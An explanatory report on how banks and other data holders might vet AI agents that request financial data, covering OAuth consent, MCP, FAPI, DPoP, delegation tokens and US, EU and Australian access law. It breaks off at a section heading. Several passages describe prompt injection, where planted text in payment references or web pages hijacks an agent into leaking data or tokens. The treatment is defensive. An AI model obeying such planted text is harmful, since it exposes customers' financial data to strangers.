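# Compliance gates for AI agents that read financial data

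## Financial data, AI agents and the point where access is decided

A compliance gate is a check that an organisation holding financial data runs on an incoming request before releasing any. Banks already ask which firm is calling and whether the customer agreed. A compliance gate also requires the caller to prove that someone runs and controls its software acceptably, for instance that a named firm keeps logs, has tested the software and can stop it. This requirement matters more now that some callers are AI agents. An agent is software built around an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, including requests to other firms' systems, without a person directing each one.

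Besides the agent, four parties take part. The customer is the person or business whose data the agent wants to read. The operator runs the agent and is responsible for it. Software cannot sign a contract or pay a fine, so any promise about the agent's behaviour comes from the operator. The resource provider, such as a bank, credit bureau or market-data vendor, holds the data and decides whether to release it. An aggregator often stands in between, connecting many apps to many banks and passing on data that customers have agreed to share. The customer and operator can be the same person, as when someone runs an agent on a laptop at home, and then the bank has no firm to vet.

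Financial data comes in three kinds: account records, credit files and licensed market data. Account records show balances, transactions and regular payments. A few months of them can reveal a person's salary, payments to a clinic or a gambling habit, along with the names of the people on the other side of each payment. Credit files are histories of borrowing and repayment. Credit bureaus assemble them, mostly from lenders' data, and the people they describe seldom deal with the bureau themselves. Licensed market data, such as live share prices, is not about private individuals. Exchanges and vendors sell it under licences that limit who may see it, who may pass it on and sometimes whether a program may compute with it. A customer's agreement can be enough to allow access to account records. Access to a credit file usually requires a lawful purpose as well, and access to a price feed depends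 on a contract with the vendor.

### One request, step by step

For example, a user might ask a budgeting agent why her current account runs out of money before payday. The agent needs only that account's transactions for the 90 days from 3 July to 30 September 2026.

The usual way to ask is OAuth, a framework that lets a customer open part of an account to outside software without handing over her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, separates four roles. The resource owner is the customer. The client is the software that asks, here the agent and whatever the operator has built around it. An authorization server issues access tokens, and a resource server holds the data and accepts those tokens. In this example the bank runs both servers, and the request goes to its API, the interface through which one program asks another for data. The UK's standard for such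 requests, Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, fills in the steps:

1. The operator's software identifies itself to the bank and files a consent record. The record lists the permissions sought, an optional expiry date, and the start and end of the transaction history. The bank replies with an identifier. So far the record is only the operator's claim about what the customer agreed to.
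2. The software sends the customer to the bank, along with the identifier. The bank checks her identity, shows her the consent and asks which accounts it should cover. She can accept or refuse the whole; she cannot strike out a line. Alternatively the bank can ask for her approval on a separate device, which suits an agent that works while she is away from the screen.
3. The bank sends her back with a code, and the software exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived digital credential with the scope "accounts". Scope means the set of data and operations that a token covers.
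4. The software presents the token and asks for the list of accounts, then for the transactions of the one it wants. The bank checks the token, compares the request with the consent record and returns the list.

The word "accounts" describes access only broadly, and the consent record behind the token sets the actual limits. Monzo is a UK bank that carries out step 2 inside the customer's own banking app. Its developer documentation, *Open Banking*, warns that requests for transactions outside the agreed dates will fail. Permissions also determine which fields the bank returns. A "basic" permission leaves out who paid or received the money, while a "detail" permission includes it, and a budgeting agent can hardly sort spending without that information. On the consent screen the customer reads "Details of your transactions", wording that Open Banking's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS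 journeys* (2026) prescribes for both banks and apps.

The data a bank returns can include other people's information. Monzo's sample response shows a £150 credit with the payer's name, sort code and account number, although the payer took no part in the consent. Under the UK standard, a gap in the list of transactions does not prove that none took place, since the bank may not supply records for those dates or the consent may not cover them. The bank may include the first and last dates available, and software that ignores them could wrongly report that the customer spent nothing in a given month.

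When an access token expires, the software can get a new one with a refresh token, a second credential that it sends only to the authorization server. A UK consent need not have an expiry date, but the customer can withdraw it through the operator or directly at the bank, which must then cut off access.

### Three routes to the same data

The exchange above is the direct route, in which the operator's software calls the bank's API with a token. The bank knows the operator, holds the consent record and can revoke one client's access without affecting the others. The drawback is that Monzo opens its API only to licensed third parties, so a customer who runs her own agent at home cannot call it directly.

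Many agents will read financial data through an intermediary, such as an aggregator or a tool server. An aggregator hides the differences between banks. Mastercard's *Get Account Transactions*, for example, uses one request format for seven bank API profiles, including Polish, Czech and Slovak ones. In the US, agents can read some JPMorgan Chase data, such as balances, through the aggregator Plaid, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). In these cases the bank deals with the aggregator, and it may not know that an agent is behind the call unless the aggregator passes on the agent's identity.

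A tool server offers an AI model a set of operations it can call. Most discussion of tool servers concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between three pieces of software. The host is the application the person uses, and it manages the model, handles consent and keeps the whole conversation. The host starts clients, each of which connects to one server. The server exposes tools, such as "list transactions", often by wrapping an existing API in a model-readable description. By design, a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see the other servers. This is good for the customer's privacy, but it also means that a bank running an MCP server sees the request and learns little about why it was made.

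Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where a server uses it over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) follows OAuth. A client that calls without a valid token gets an error, which should name the scope it needs. A client whose token is too narrow should get a different error listing what is missing. The server must accept only tokens meant for its own resources and must not pass on any others, so a third-party tool server in front of a bank has to obtain its own access to the bank. South (2025) found that MCP had not fully standardised how servers get this kind of access and that builders often relied on custom solutions, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards.

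MCP is in wide use, at least among developers. When Model Context Protocol (2026) released the current version on 28 July, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, though downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are running. The new version puts the name of the requested tool in the header of each web request, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or refuse a call without opening its body. This does not make a connection read-only. Charles Schwab, a US broker, is developing MCP connections that let agents look up balances but not move money, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab applies.

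Credential login is the oldest and crudest route. The customer gives the agent her username and password, and the agent signs in to the bank's website as her, often copying the data from the screen. The problems Hardt listed in 2012 still apply. The third party has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The customer cannot revoke one app's access without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one app exposes everything behind the password.

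Software was logging in to bank accounts with customers' passwords long before current AI agents. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* (2019) describes a start-up called Cushion, whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts to dispute bank fees. One large bank threatened to block Cushion's servers and urged it to go through a vetted middleman with access to the bank's API. The founder feared that this would stop Cushion from disputing fees at all, a concern that broadly explains why apps kept using passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) says that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent with the customer's password from the customer. Several large US banks were blocking such agents by October 2026, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.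 A compliance gate that relies on evidence from the caller cannot identify these agents, because they present themselves as the customer.

### How an agent differs from a fixed app

A conventional budgeting app makes much the same calls for every user, and an engineer can list them by reading the code. An agent works in a loop. In an August 2026 opinion piece for Observer, a writer from the bank Sygnum described how an agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides the next step, until the task is complete. Each call depends on what the last one returned, so nobody can list the calls in advance.

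In the running example, the agent might read the transactions, notice a direct debit it cannot explain, and ask for the full list of direct debits, which needs a separate permission. It might then request a year of history instead of 90 days. The bank will refuse both requests, so the original limits hold. But under MCP, a client that acts for a user and lacks a scope should ask for a wider one, and the customer then sees another consent prompt. South warns that people who face many such prompts start approving them by reflex. The customer's instruction is also less specific than a button press in an app, because "help me stop running out of money" leaves the agent to work out how much data the job requires.

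The text an agent reads can also change what it does, whereas a fixed app would store the same text and display it. Language models take instructions and data in the same form, as text, and do not reliably keep the two apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text that the model then follows as if its user had written it. A transaction list contains text from strangers, since whoever sends a payment usually writes the reference line. A payment reference leaves little room for an attack, but a budgeting agent that also opens emailed receipts or merchants' websites reads much longer passages written by strangers.

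An agent can also pass work to another agent. The budgeting agent might send the transaction list to another company's agent, which sorts payments into categories. Agents can find one another through A2A, a Google protocol under which each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file giving its name, address, skills and authentication requirements (*AI Identity*, 2026). The card is the agent's own description of itself, so a bank learns little from it about how the operator runs the agent. Passing on authority is harder than passing on data. South argues that the organisation at the end of such a chain must be able to verify every handover back to the original user, and that each handover should narrow the permissions. Some token formats can narrow permissions, but revoking tokens that have already been passed down the chain remains a largely unsolved problem.

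### Four questions

A resource provider can ask four separate questions about a request. The table applies them to the budgeting agent, under the hypothetical condition that the bank releases transactions only to agents independently tested for resistance to prompt injection within the past six months.

| Question | What the bank examines | The budgeting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is calling? | The operator's registration and digital certificate | Registered, certificate valid: pass |
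| What did the customer allow? | The token and the consent record | One account, 3 July to 30 September: pass |
| Has the call been paid for? | The contract or a payment record | No fee due: pass |
| Is the agent properly governed? | Evidence about the operator's controls | No test on record: fail |

The customer cannot repair that failure. She can agree to share her own data, but she cannot know whether the operator tested the agent. The certificate does not help either, because it identifies a firm or its software but not how the firm runs the model. Payment is irrelevant here, although it decides many requests for licensed market data. Some newer schemes combine payment with identity. South describes one, KYAPay, that puts identity claims and payment details into a single token.

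The four questions overlap in some cases. If the budgeting agent sends raw transactions to another company's agent, the bank could treat that as a breach of what the customer allowed or as poor governance. The questions are still worth separating because each needs its own evidence, and an ordinary request has no field for evidence of governance. The UK consent record contains only permissions, an expiry, a start date and an end date. The standard also provides for a "Risk" section in the message for business security concerns that the industry identifies, but the industry has identified none for account information. MCP's authorization errors cover a missing or invalid token, insufficient permission and a malformed request, so a server refusing an agent for lack of a safety test would have to stretch the definition of one of these errors or use a new one.

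A working pattern for the missing piece exists in software deployment. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that requests to put new software into live use. The agent must first collect signed statements from three separate services, which run the automated tests, the code review and the security scan. A central hub verifies each signature, confirms that each statement applies to this particular action and has not expired, and checks that nothing is missing before applying its policy, the written rules that turn checked facts into a decision. This example is not evidence that the pattern would work for a bank, where the facts are harder to establish. A test suite passes or fails within minutes, but a bank would want to know how an outside firm behaves over months.

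The other difficulty is when to check governance. A bank can do so when it issues a token or each time the agent calls. Checking only at issue takes less work, but if the consent has no expiry date, the operator could replace the underlying model a week after the customer approves, and the bank would keep answering requests from an untested agent.

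## The legal conditions on access that exist already

Several laws already set conditions that a company must meet before it can read someone's financial data. Lawmakers wrote them for lenders, employers and budgeting apps, and none has a provision on AI agents. All of them put their duties on a firm or a person, so the operator of the budgeting agent is the party to examine. It is harder to settle how the laws apply to the stated purpose and to outside model providers. An operator usually has to state a purpose before it reads any data, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Many operators also rent their AI model from another company, whose servers receive the customer's transactions whenever the agent reasons about them.

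### Credit files and permissible purpose

The oldest of these laws, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, governs how firms collect, pass on and use information about a person's creditworthiness, character and way of living, according to the Federal Register's *Fair Credit Reporting (Regulation V)* (2011). A credit bureau may release a report only for a "permissible purpose" listed in the Act. These include lending to the person, insuring her, hiring her, meeting a business need in a transaction she started, and following her written instructions.

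A firm that wants reports must first identify itself to the bureau and certify both its purpose and that it will use the reports for nothing else. The bureau must make a reasonable effort to check the firm's identity and stated use before providing the first report. The bureau must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the real purpose is not on the list. One general certification can cover all later reports, so a bureau may do most of its vetting once, when the firm signs up. A reseller must tell the bureau who the end user is and what that user wants the reports for.

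A firm that wilfully breaks these rules can owe the subject of the report between $100 and $1,000, even without proof of financial loss, and a court can add punitive damages. Obtaining a report under false pretences is a crime.

Suppose a US version of the budgeting agent needs the customer's credit file to see how much of her pay goes on debts. The operator would be the user, and her written instructions would supply the purpose. This ground suits an open-ended agent better than the others, since she can ask for help with her budget without listing every use of the file. But the operator has certified that it will use the report for nothing else, so if her instructions are vague, it may have to argue later about what they covered. The Act has no clause on model suppliers. An operator that sends the file to a supplier only to get an answer back can argue that the use is still its own. If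 the supplier kept the file to train a general model, nobody would have certified that purpose.

### Bank and card data under Section 1033

The credit reporting law allows a bureau to release data but seldom requires it to serve a third party. In contrast, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to make account information available to a consumer who asks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule implementing this requirement in October 2024. A court has since stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the CFPB is rewriting it. The 2024 text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations and is still the fullest federal account of what an app would have to prove to a US bank.

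The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) covers current and savings accounts, credit cards and payment services such as digital wallets. It does not cover credit files or market data, and it exempts the smallest banks, broadly those with no more than $850 million in assets.

To become an "authorized third party", an operator must be acting for a customer who has asked it for a product or service. eCFR's *Authorized Third Parties*, the government's online text as of July 2026, sets out the procedure. The operator gives the customer a disclosure, separate from its other paperwork, that names the operator, the bank and any aggregator. The disclosure also briefly describes the product, lists the categories of data, and explains how long collection will last and how to stop it. The operator certifies in the disclosure that it accepts the rule's obligations, and the customer signs it.

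Under those obligations the operator may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the product she asked for. It cannot treat targeted advertising, cross-selling or the sale of her data as part of another product. It must run a security programme that meets federal standards. After a year it must stop collecting her data unless she authorises it again. Operators under the Bureau's authority must keep records of their compliance for at least three years after her latest authorisation.

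The bank needs much less. eCFR's *§ 1033.331 Responding to requests for information* obliges it to release the data once it has enough information to do the following:

- authenticate the customer;
- authenticate the operator;
- document that the operator followed the authorisation procedure;
- identify the data requested.

The bank may also ask the customer to confirm the accounts and the categories of data, but it cannot use this step to stall. The text lists as a violation the example of a bank that seeks confirmation through a channel the customer does not normally use, knowing the reply will take a long time. Nothing on the list concerns how the operator runs its software.

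The rule sets no scale of fines for operators that break their promises. The Bureau could act against an operator for a false certification under its general powers against unfair or deceptive conduct. A bank would also have a reason to refuse access to an operator whose data security failed.

The rule defines a third party as any person other than the customer and the bank. Software is not a person, so the agent's operator must sign the certification, however much of the work the agent does. If the customer runs the agent on her own laptop, there is no third party to sign. She is a consumer requesting her own records, and the bank need only authenticate her and identify the data. She could download her transactions as a machine-readable file, which the bank must provide on request, and give the file to the agent. It is less clear how the rule applies if the agent signs in and downloads the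 file itself. The rule forbids third parties from using a customer's password to access the bank's API, but it does not ban screen scraping.

An agent's purpose is probably easy to state, because the disclosure needs only a brief description of the product, such as "a service that analyses your spending and suggests changes". The categories of data are more of a constraint. In the running example, the agent reads the transactions and then asks for a list of direct debits. Under the US rule, payments that the customer has scheduled through her bank are "upcoming bill information", a separate category from past transactions. If the disclosure listed only transactions, the operator would need a new authorisation.

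The agent's other request, for a year of history instead of 90 days, would probably succeed in the US, because the US categories don't specify dates and a bank satisfies the rule by making 24 months available. The UK consent record would block it. In the US, the operator has to judge whether a full year is reasonably necessary. An operator could limit the risk by capping in code what its agent may request. Otherwise it has to defend each of the agent's choices afterwards.

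Sending transactions to a model supplier's servers almost certainly counts as onward sharing. The eCFR defines "use" of the data to include providing it to other third parties, and the supplier is neither the customer nor the bank. The operator must therefore bind the supplier by contract to the limits on purpose, duration and security, and the supplier must bind anyone it passes the data to. An operator that runs the model on its own machines does not share the data with the supplier.

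An aggregator must certify its compliance directly to the customer, and the disclosure must name the aggregator. A model supplier is not an aggregator because it does not help the operator gain access to the data, so the customer learns the supplier's name only if she asks who received her data. The operator may use the data to improve the product she requested, but improving the supplier's general model for other customers is hard to justify on that basis.

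### An injunction and a rewrite

Forcht Bank, a Kentucky bank, and two banking associations sued on the day the Bureau finalised the rule. Under new leadership in 2025, the Bureau told the court that the rule was unlawful, then announced that it would rewrite it, and the court paused the case. The court also moved the largest banks' compliance date from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and on 29 October 2025 it granted an injunction against enforcement.

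The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) bears directly on AI agents because it concerns who may request data on someone else's behalf. The statute defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for that individual. "Agent" here means a person with legal authority to act for another, not software. Agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for. The court read "representative" in light of those neighboring words and concluded that the banks would probably win their argument that a representative must owe a similar duty. The Financial Technology Association, an industry group defending the rule, had argued for the dictionary meaning, someone who stands for or acts on behalf of another.

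The court also held that the Bureau had probably acted unlawfully by not considering the combined effect of several provisions on data security. Among other things, the banks had pointed to the narrow grounds for refusing access and the lack of a ban on screen scraping.

If the court's reading of "representative" holds, an operator on ordinary commercial terms has no right under Section 1033 to fetch a customer's data. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* describes how the Bureau asked the public in August 2025 whether to limit access to people with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* warns that the narrower reading favoured by bank groups could exclude aggregators and other service providers. A fiduciary duty would be a kind of governance condition, but it would be hard to build into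 a gate, because courts enforce it after something has gone wrong and software cannot easily check it beforehand.

Reports differ on how long the injunction lasts. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB’s Open Banking Rule* (2025), it runs until the Bureau finishes its reconsideration. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Win Reprieve on Data Access Rule During Trump CFPB Revamp* (2025) reports that it ends one year after the litigation concludes, as the banks had requested. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that an appeal is on hold while the Bureau revises the rule.

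The Bureau has sent a proposed replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (6 August 2026). Such reviews normally take no more than 90 days. National Law Review, writing after 20 October, still listed the proposal as under review and unpublished. Once the Bureau publishes it, the public will then be able to comment, so a final rule is some way off.

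Fees have drawn most of the attention. The 2024 rule bans banks from charging either the customer or the operator for access. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported in June 2026 that the Bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. This would affect agents more than fixed apps, because an operator cannot know in advance how many requests an agent will need for a task. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on the fee structure.

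Fees are a small part of the rule, however. Consumer Finance Monitor expects most of the duties on banks and operators to survive in some form. National Law Review argues that if the new rule confirms access by token and allows reasonable fees, banks will have a legal basis and a financial motive to treat an AI agent as an authorised third party.

### Europe: a licence and a certificate

European regulators vet the operator before it accesses bank data. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, a firm that collects a customer's payment-account data from her banks and presents it to her online provides an "account information service" and must register with a national regulator. Its application must describe its business plan, directors, governance arrangements, internal controls, security policy and incident-handling procedures. The firm must also hold professional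 indemnity insurance.

European law already requires a firm to give its regulator documentary evidence of its governance before it starts work. The bank sees only the resulting registration. In each session, the firm identifies itself to the bank with a qualified certificate, a digital credential from a supervised issuer. The certificate contains the firm's registration number, its permitted role and the name of its regulator. If the firm breaks the rules, the regulator can withdraw its registration, and the firm then loses its right to connect to the bank's systems.

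PSD2 requires the customer's explicit consent and limits the operator to the accounts she chooses. The operator may not use, access or store the data for anything except the service she explicitly requested. A budgeting agent can meet this condition if its operator describes the service as budgeting. The operator of a general assistant that does whatever its user asks has more trouble naming the service in advance.

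The EU's technical standards also let an operator fetch information at most four times in 24 hours when the customer is not actively requesting it, unless the bank agrees to more. The limit suits an app that refreshes balances in the background. But if a customer gives an agent a task at breakfast and it is still calling the bank at lunchtime, it is unclear whether she is still actively requesting the data.

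PSD2 does not prohibit an operator from sending transaction data to a model supplier. EU data protection law classes a supplier that works only on the operator's instructions as a processor and requires a written contract between them. A supplier that used the data for its own purposes would exceed that role, and an operator that allowed this would breach PSD2's limits on what the data may be used for.

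The UK kept most of these rules after leaving the EU, so they apply to the budgeting agent in the running example. UK operators must also ask the customer at least every 90 days whether she still agrees, even if the consent record at the bank has no expiry date.

Banks still apply PSD2, but the EU plans to replace it. The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in June 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025. A companion proposal on financial data access would extend customers' sharing rights to loans, savings, investments and some pensions and insurance. Firms that read this data would need a licence, and the firms that hold it could charge reasonable compensation. Parliament and the member states began negotiating that proposal in 2025.

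### Australia: accreditation

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets customers direct banks, and some other businesses, to share data about them. A firm that wants to receive the data directly from a bank needs accreditation from the competition regulator, the ACCC. It must show that it is a fit and proper person, protects data to a set standard, has adequate insurance and gives customers somewhere to take complaints. For full accreditation, an independent assurer must report on the firm's security controls, and the firm must keep providing evidence after it is accredited. The bank checks the firm against the regulator's register before sharing any data. A firm that breaks the rules risks civil penalties and can lose its accreditation.

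Of the regimes described here, this one comes closest to a governance gate, because an outside party must repeatedly examine how the firm works. But the examination covers information security, so an accredited firm could offer customers an agent without anyone testing how the agent responds to planted instructions.

The Australian rules are also the strictest on the request for more history in the running example. A firm may ask only for the data it reasonably needs for the service, and this limit covers the length of the period as well as the type of data. A question about one direct debit would not justify asking for a year of transactions. Consent must be for a specific purpose, and an individual's consent lasts at most 12 months.

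An operator without accreditation can work as the representative of an accredited firm, which is then responsible for the operator's conduct. A model supplier would usually be an outsourced service provider under a written contract. The law treats anything that supplier does with the data as the accredited firm's own act.

### When a governance condition is itself unlawful

The laws that create rights of access to financial data limit the conditions a bank may add. Otherwise, a bank could agree to share data and then make the right nearly useless by demanding paperwork that few competitors could produce. Some governance gates would break these laws.

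EU law restricts banks the most. A bank must treat requests from a registered operator without discrimination unless it has objective reasons, and it cannot make access depend on a contract with the operator. The technical standards forbid banks to create obstacles in the interfaces they build for operators, such as requiring registrations beyond those in PSD2 or making additional checks of the customer's consent. A bank that demanded a prompt-injection test from every registered operator would probably be creating such an obstacle. A bank may block a particular operator for objectively justified and documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it must then report the incident to its regulator.

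Registration is therefore the natural place for a governance condition in Europe. Registered firms must tell the regulator when the information they supplied changes. An operator that replaced its model might have to report the change, but only if the controls it had described depended on the old model.

In Australia, a bank may refuse to share data with an accredited firm if it considers this necessary to prevent physical, psychological or financial harm or abuse. It may also refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that sharing would damage the security or stability of its own systems or the register of accredited firms. Neither ground obviously covers an agent that has simply not been tested. A bank with evidence that a particular agent had leaked customers' data could make a better case for refusing.

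The 2024 US rule gives banks more room to refuse access. It forbids a bank to do anything it knows or should know is likely to "prevent, interfere with, or materially discourage" access, in the CFPB's words. But under the CFPB's *§ 1033.321 Interface access*, a bank may refuse on grounds of risk if the refusal follows from policies reasonably designed to meet the law on bank safety, information security or risk management. The refusal must also relate directly to a specific risk the bank knows about, and the bank must apply the policy consistently and without discrimination.

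A bank could tie the six-month prompt-injection test in the running example to its duty to keep customer information secure, since a hijacked agent might send transaction data to a stranger. The bank's case would be stronger if the test came from an industry standard adopted by a body that the Bureau recognises, and if the bank gave operators its criteria on request. Its case would be weaker if it invented the six-month limit itself, or if it required the test of rivals' agents but waived it for its business partners.

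A bank may turn away an operator that presents no evidence of adequate security. An operator with an ordinary security audit but no prompt-injection test has presented some evidence, so the bank would have to justify a refusal by pointing to a specific risk, and a general worry about AI might not be enough. A condition unrelated to security or risk management, such as publishing an ethics statement, would probably fail.

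The rule also requires the bank to record the basis for each refusal and promptly tell the operator the reason. The bank's API must give a proper response to at least 99.5% of requests each month, within a commercially reasonable time. A refusal with an explanation can count as a proper response, but a request that times out while the gate checks evidence counts against the bank. The bank also may not unreasonably limit how often an operator calls the API, which matters for agents that make many small requests.

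None of these limits binds US banks while the injunction lasts, but much data sharing happens without them. By 2024 at least 100 million consumers had authorised third parties to access their financial data, according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). This sharing relies on an exception in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for disclosures that a customer consents to or directs. Without an exception, the act, an older privacy law, generally requires a bank to give notice and a chance to opt out before it discloses customer information to an unaffiliated firm. The exception allows banks to share data but does not require them to, so they can put governance conditions in their contracts with aggregators and operators, and can also charge them.

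Bank regulators may soon give banks less reason to impose such conditions. On 11 September 2026, four federal agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on how banks should manage risks from outside firms, according to Mondaq's *From Process To Principles*. The replacement would set no generally expected contract terms and would treat accepting some third-party risk as a valid choice. A bank could still refuse an untested agent, but it would be harder to claim that its supervisors required it to. Comments close on 16 November, and the 2023 guidance applies until the agencies finish.

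Credit bureaus and market-data vendors have more freedom to set conditions on access than banks that are subject to an access rule. People can see their own credit files, but the credit reporting law gives an AI agent's operator no general right to receive them. A bureau can therefore ask for more than the certification the law requires. A market-data vendor could also make a governance test a term of its licence, subject mainly to competition law.

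## Proving which agent is calling and on whose behalf

A resource provider can enforce conditions on an operator only if it knows who is calling. For the budgeting agent, the bank needs to know that the caller is an agent, which agent it is, who operates it and which customer it is working for. Open banking's existing checks identify the operator and the customer fairly reliably but reveal much less about the agent.

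### Registering the operator's software

Before an agent makes its first request, its operator registers the software with the bank's authorization server and receives a client identifier. The identifier is only as reliable as the evidence the operator had to provide to get it. In the UK and the EU, that evidence is a certificate linking the operator to a regulator's register. MCP has relied on a much looser method, dynamic client registration, which lets any software register itself automatically. South warns that open registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no developer or firm to hold accountable. Alternatively, the operator can publish a description of its software at a web address it controls, which the server then fetches. This tells the bank which domain the software belongs to, but not whether anyone has vetted the domain's owner.

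OAuth leaves many security choices to whoever builds the server. FAPI is a stricter profile of OAuth that rules out the weaker options. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) defines the current version, a final standard since February 2025, though some banks may still run the earlier one. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes FAPI, calls it the standard of choice for open banking in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025).

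FAPI relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. Software signs a message with its private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The main rules are:

- The server accepts only "confidential" clients, meaning software that can keep a credential of its own secret. The FAPI working group knows of no way to make other clients equally safe.
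- The client proves its identity with its private key, either while setting up the encrypted connection or by signing a short statement.
- The server refuses any client that submits the customer's username and password in exchange for a token.
- The client sends the details of its request directly to the server. The customer's browser carries only a reference to them, so nobody can alter the request on its way through the browser.
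- The code that the browser brings back lasts at most 60 seconds and works once. Only the software that started the request can exchange it.
- The server binds every access token to a key that the client holds.

An agent on a customer's laptop could meet these rules if it had its own registered key, but software that thousands of people download usually comes without one.

Fett and colleagues showed by formal analysis that the profile withstands a defined set of attackers. At publication, their detailed analysis covered only tokens obtained through approval in the browser or on a separate device. The budgeting agent would use one of these two methods.

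### Why a stolen token is useless on its own

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. Tokens leak through log files, software faults and dishonest servers. If the operator lets an agent's AI model see the token, planted text might also lead the model to send it to a stranger.

A key-bound token works only for a caller that can also sign with a particular private key. One way to achieve this is DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". It is an adopted standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe an exchange that runs as follows for the budgeting agent:

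1. The operator's software creates a key pair. When it asks the bank for a token, it attaches a signed proof that contains the public key.
2. The bank's authorization server checks the signature and issues a token tied to a fingerprint of that public key.
3. For each call, the software signs a new proof. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, which is a short code computed from it.
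4. The bank's API checks the signature and compares each item with the actual request. It also checks that the key in the proof matches the fingerprint. If anything differs, it refuses the call.

Suppose a thief copies the token from a log file. If he sends the token alone, the bank refuses the request because it has no proof. If he signs a proof with his own key, the signature is valid, but the key does not match the fingerprint. If he also copies one of the operator's old proofs, it works only for one type of request to one address, and it expires quickly. The bank can also record the identifiers of the proofs it has seen and reject repeats.

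The DPoP signature does not cover the query, the part of a web address where APIs often put details such as dates, so the bank still has to compare the dates with the consent record. DPoP shows only that the caller holds the same key as whoever obtained the token. It does not identify the operator, which is why FAPI also requires the client to prove its identity.

DPoP also fails if an attacker gets malicious code running inside the client, because that code can use the key. The code could sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. The bank can block those proofs by requiring each one to include an unpredictable value that it has just issued. But it cannot stop the code from making calls through the client, a threat that Fett, Campbell and colleagues treat as outside DPoP's scope. A hijacked agent poses much the same problem, because the operator's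 software signs whatever calls the model chooses, and calls prompted by planted text therefore arrive with valid proofs.

### Naming the agent as well as the customer

If an operator runs a conventional app and several agents under one client identifier, the bank's log shows the same caller for all of them. To tell them apart, the bank needs a token that identifies the agent.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), another adopted IETF standard, distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies the customer as the caller, so whoever receives the token cannot tell the agent from the customer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both. South reports that many systems log an agent's call the same way they log the user's own. If the customer later disputes a read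 of her transactions, such a log will show it as her own.

A delegation token for the budgeting agent might contain the following. The names are invented, and the bank's signature is left out.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.bank.example",
  "sub": "cust-83f1",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "client_id": "budgetco",
  "scope": "accounts",
  "consent_id": "consent-2207",
  "iat": 1791363600,
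  "exp": 1791364200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "q7Lr...e2Y" },
  "act": { "sub": "https://budgetco.example/agents/payday" }
}
```

| Field | What the bank learns |
| --- | --- |
| `iss` | Which server issued the token, here the bank's own |
| `sub` | The customer, under a pseudonym that means nothing outside the bank |
| `aud` | The API that should accept the token; any other should refuse it |
| `client_id` | The operator's registered software |
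| `scope` | The broad type of access |
| `consent_id` | Where to find the exact limits: one account, 3 July to 30 September 2026 |
| `iat`, `exp` | When the token was issued and when it expires, here 09:00 and 09:10 UTC on 7 October 2026 |
| `cnf` | The fingerprint of the key that must sign each call |
| `act` | The agent that is acting for the customer |

The `consent_id` field is the bank's own addition, and the others come from published standards. The `act` field, short for "actor", makes this a delegation token. Without it, the bank could identify the customer and the operator but not the agent.

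To get a delegation token by token exchange, the operator's software sends the bank's authorization server two credentials, one for the customer and one for the agent. If it sends only the customer's, the server cannot issue one. Someone has to vouch for the agent's credential, and at present the operator usually does. The bank can rely on the operator's identity because a regulator checked it, but it has only the operator's word that the agent "payday" made the call.

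The `act` field also doesn't indicate whether the actor is an AI agent. The actors in Jones and colleagues' examples are an administrator and an ordinary server. The bank would have to learn from the operator's registration that "payday" runs on an AI model.

### Passing authority to a second agent

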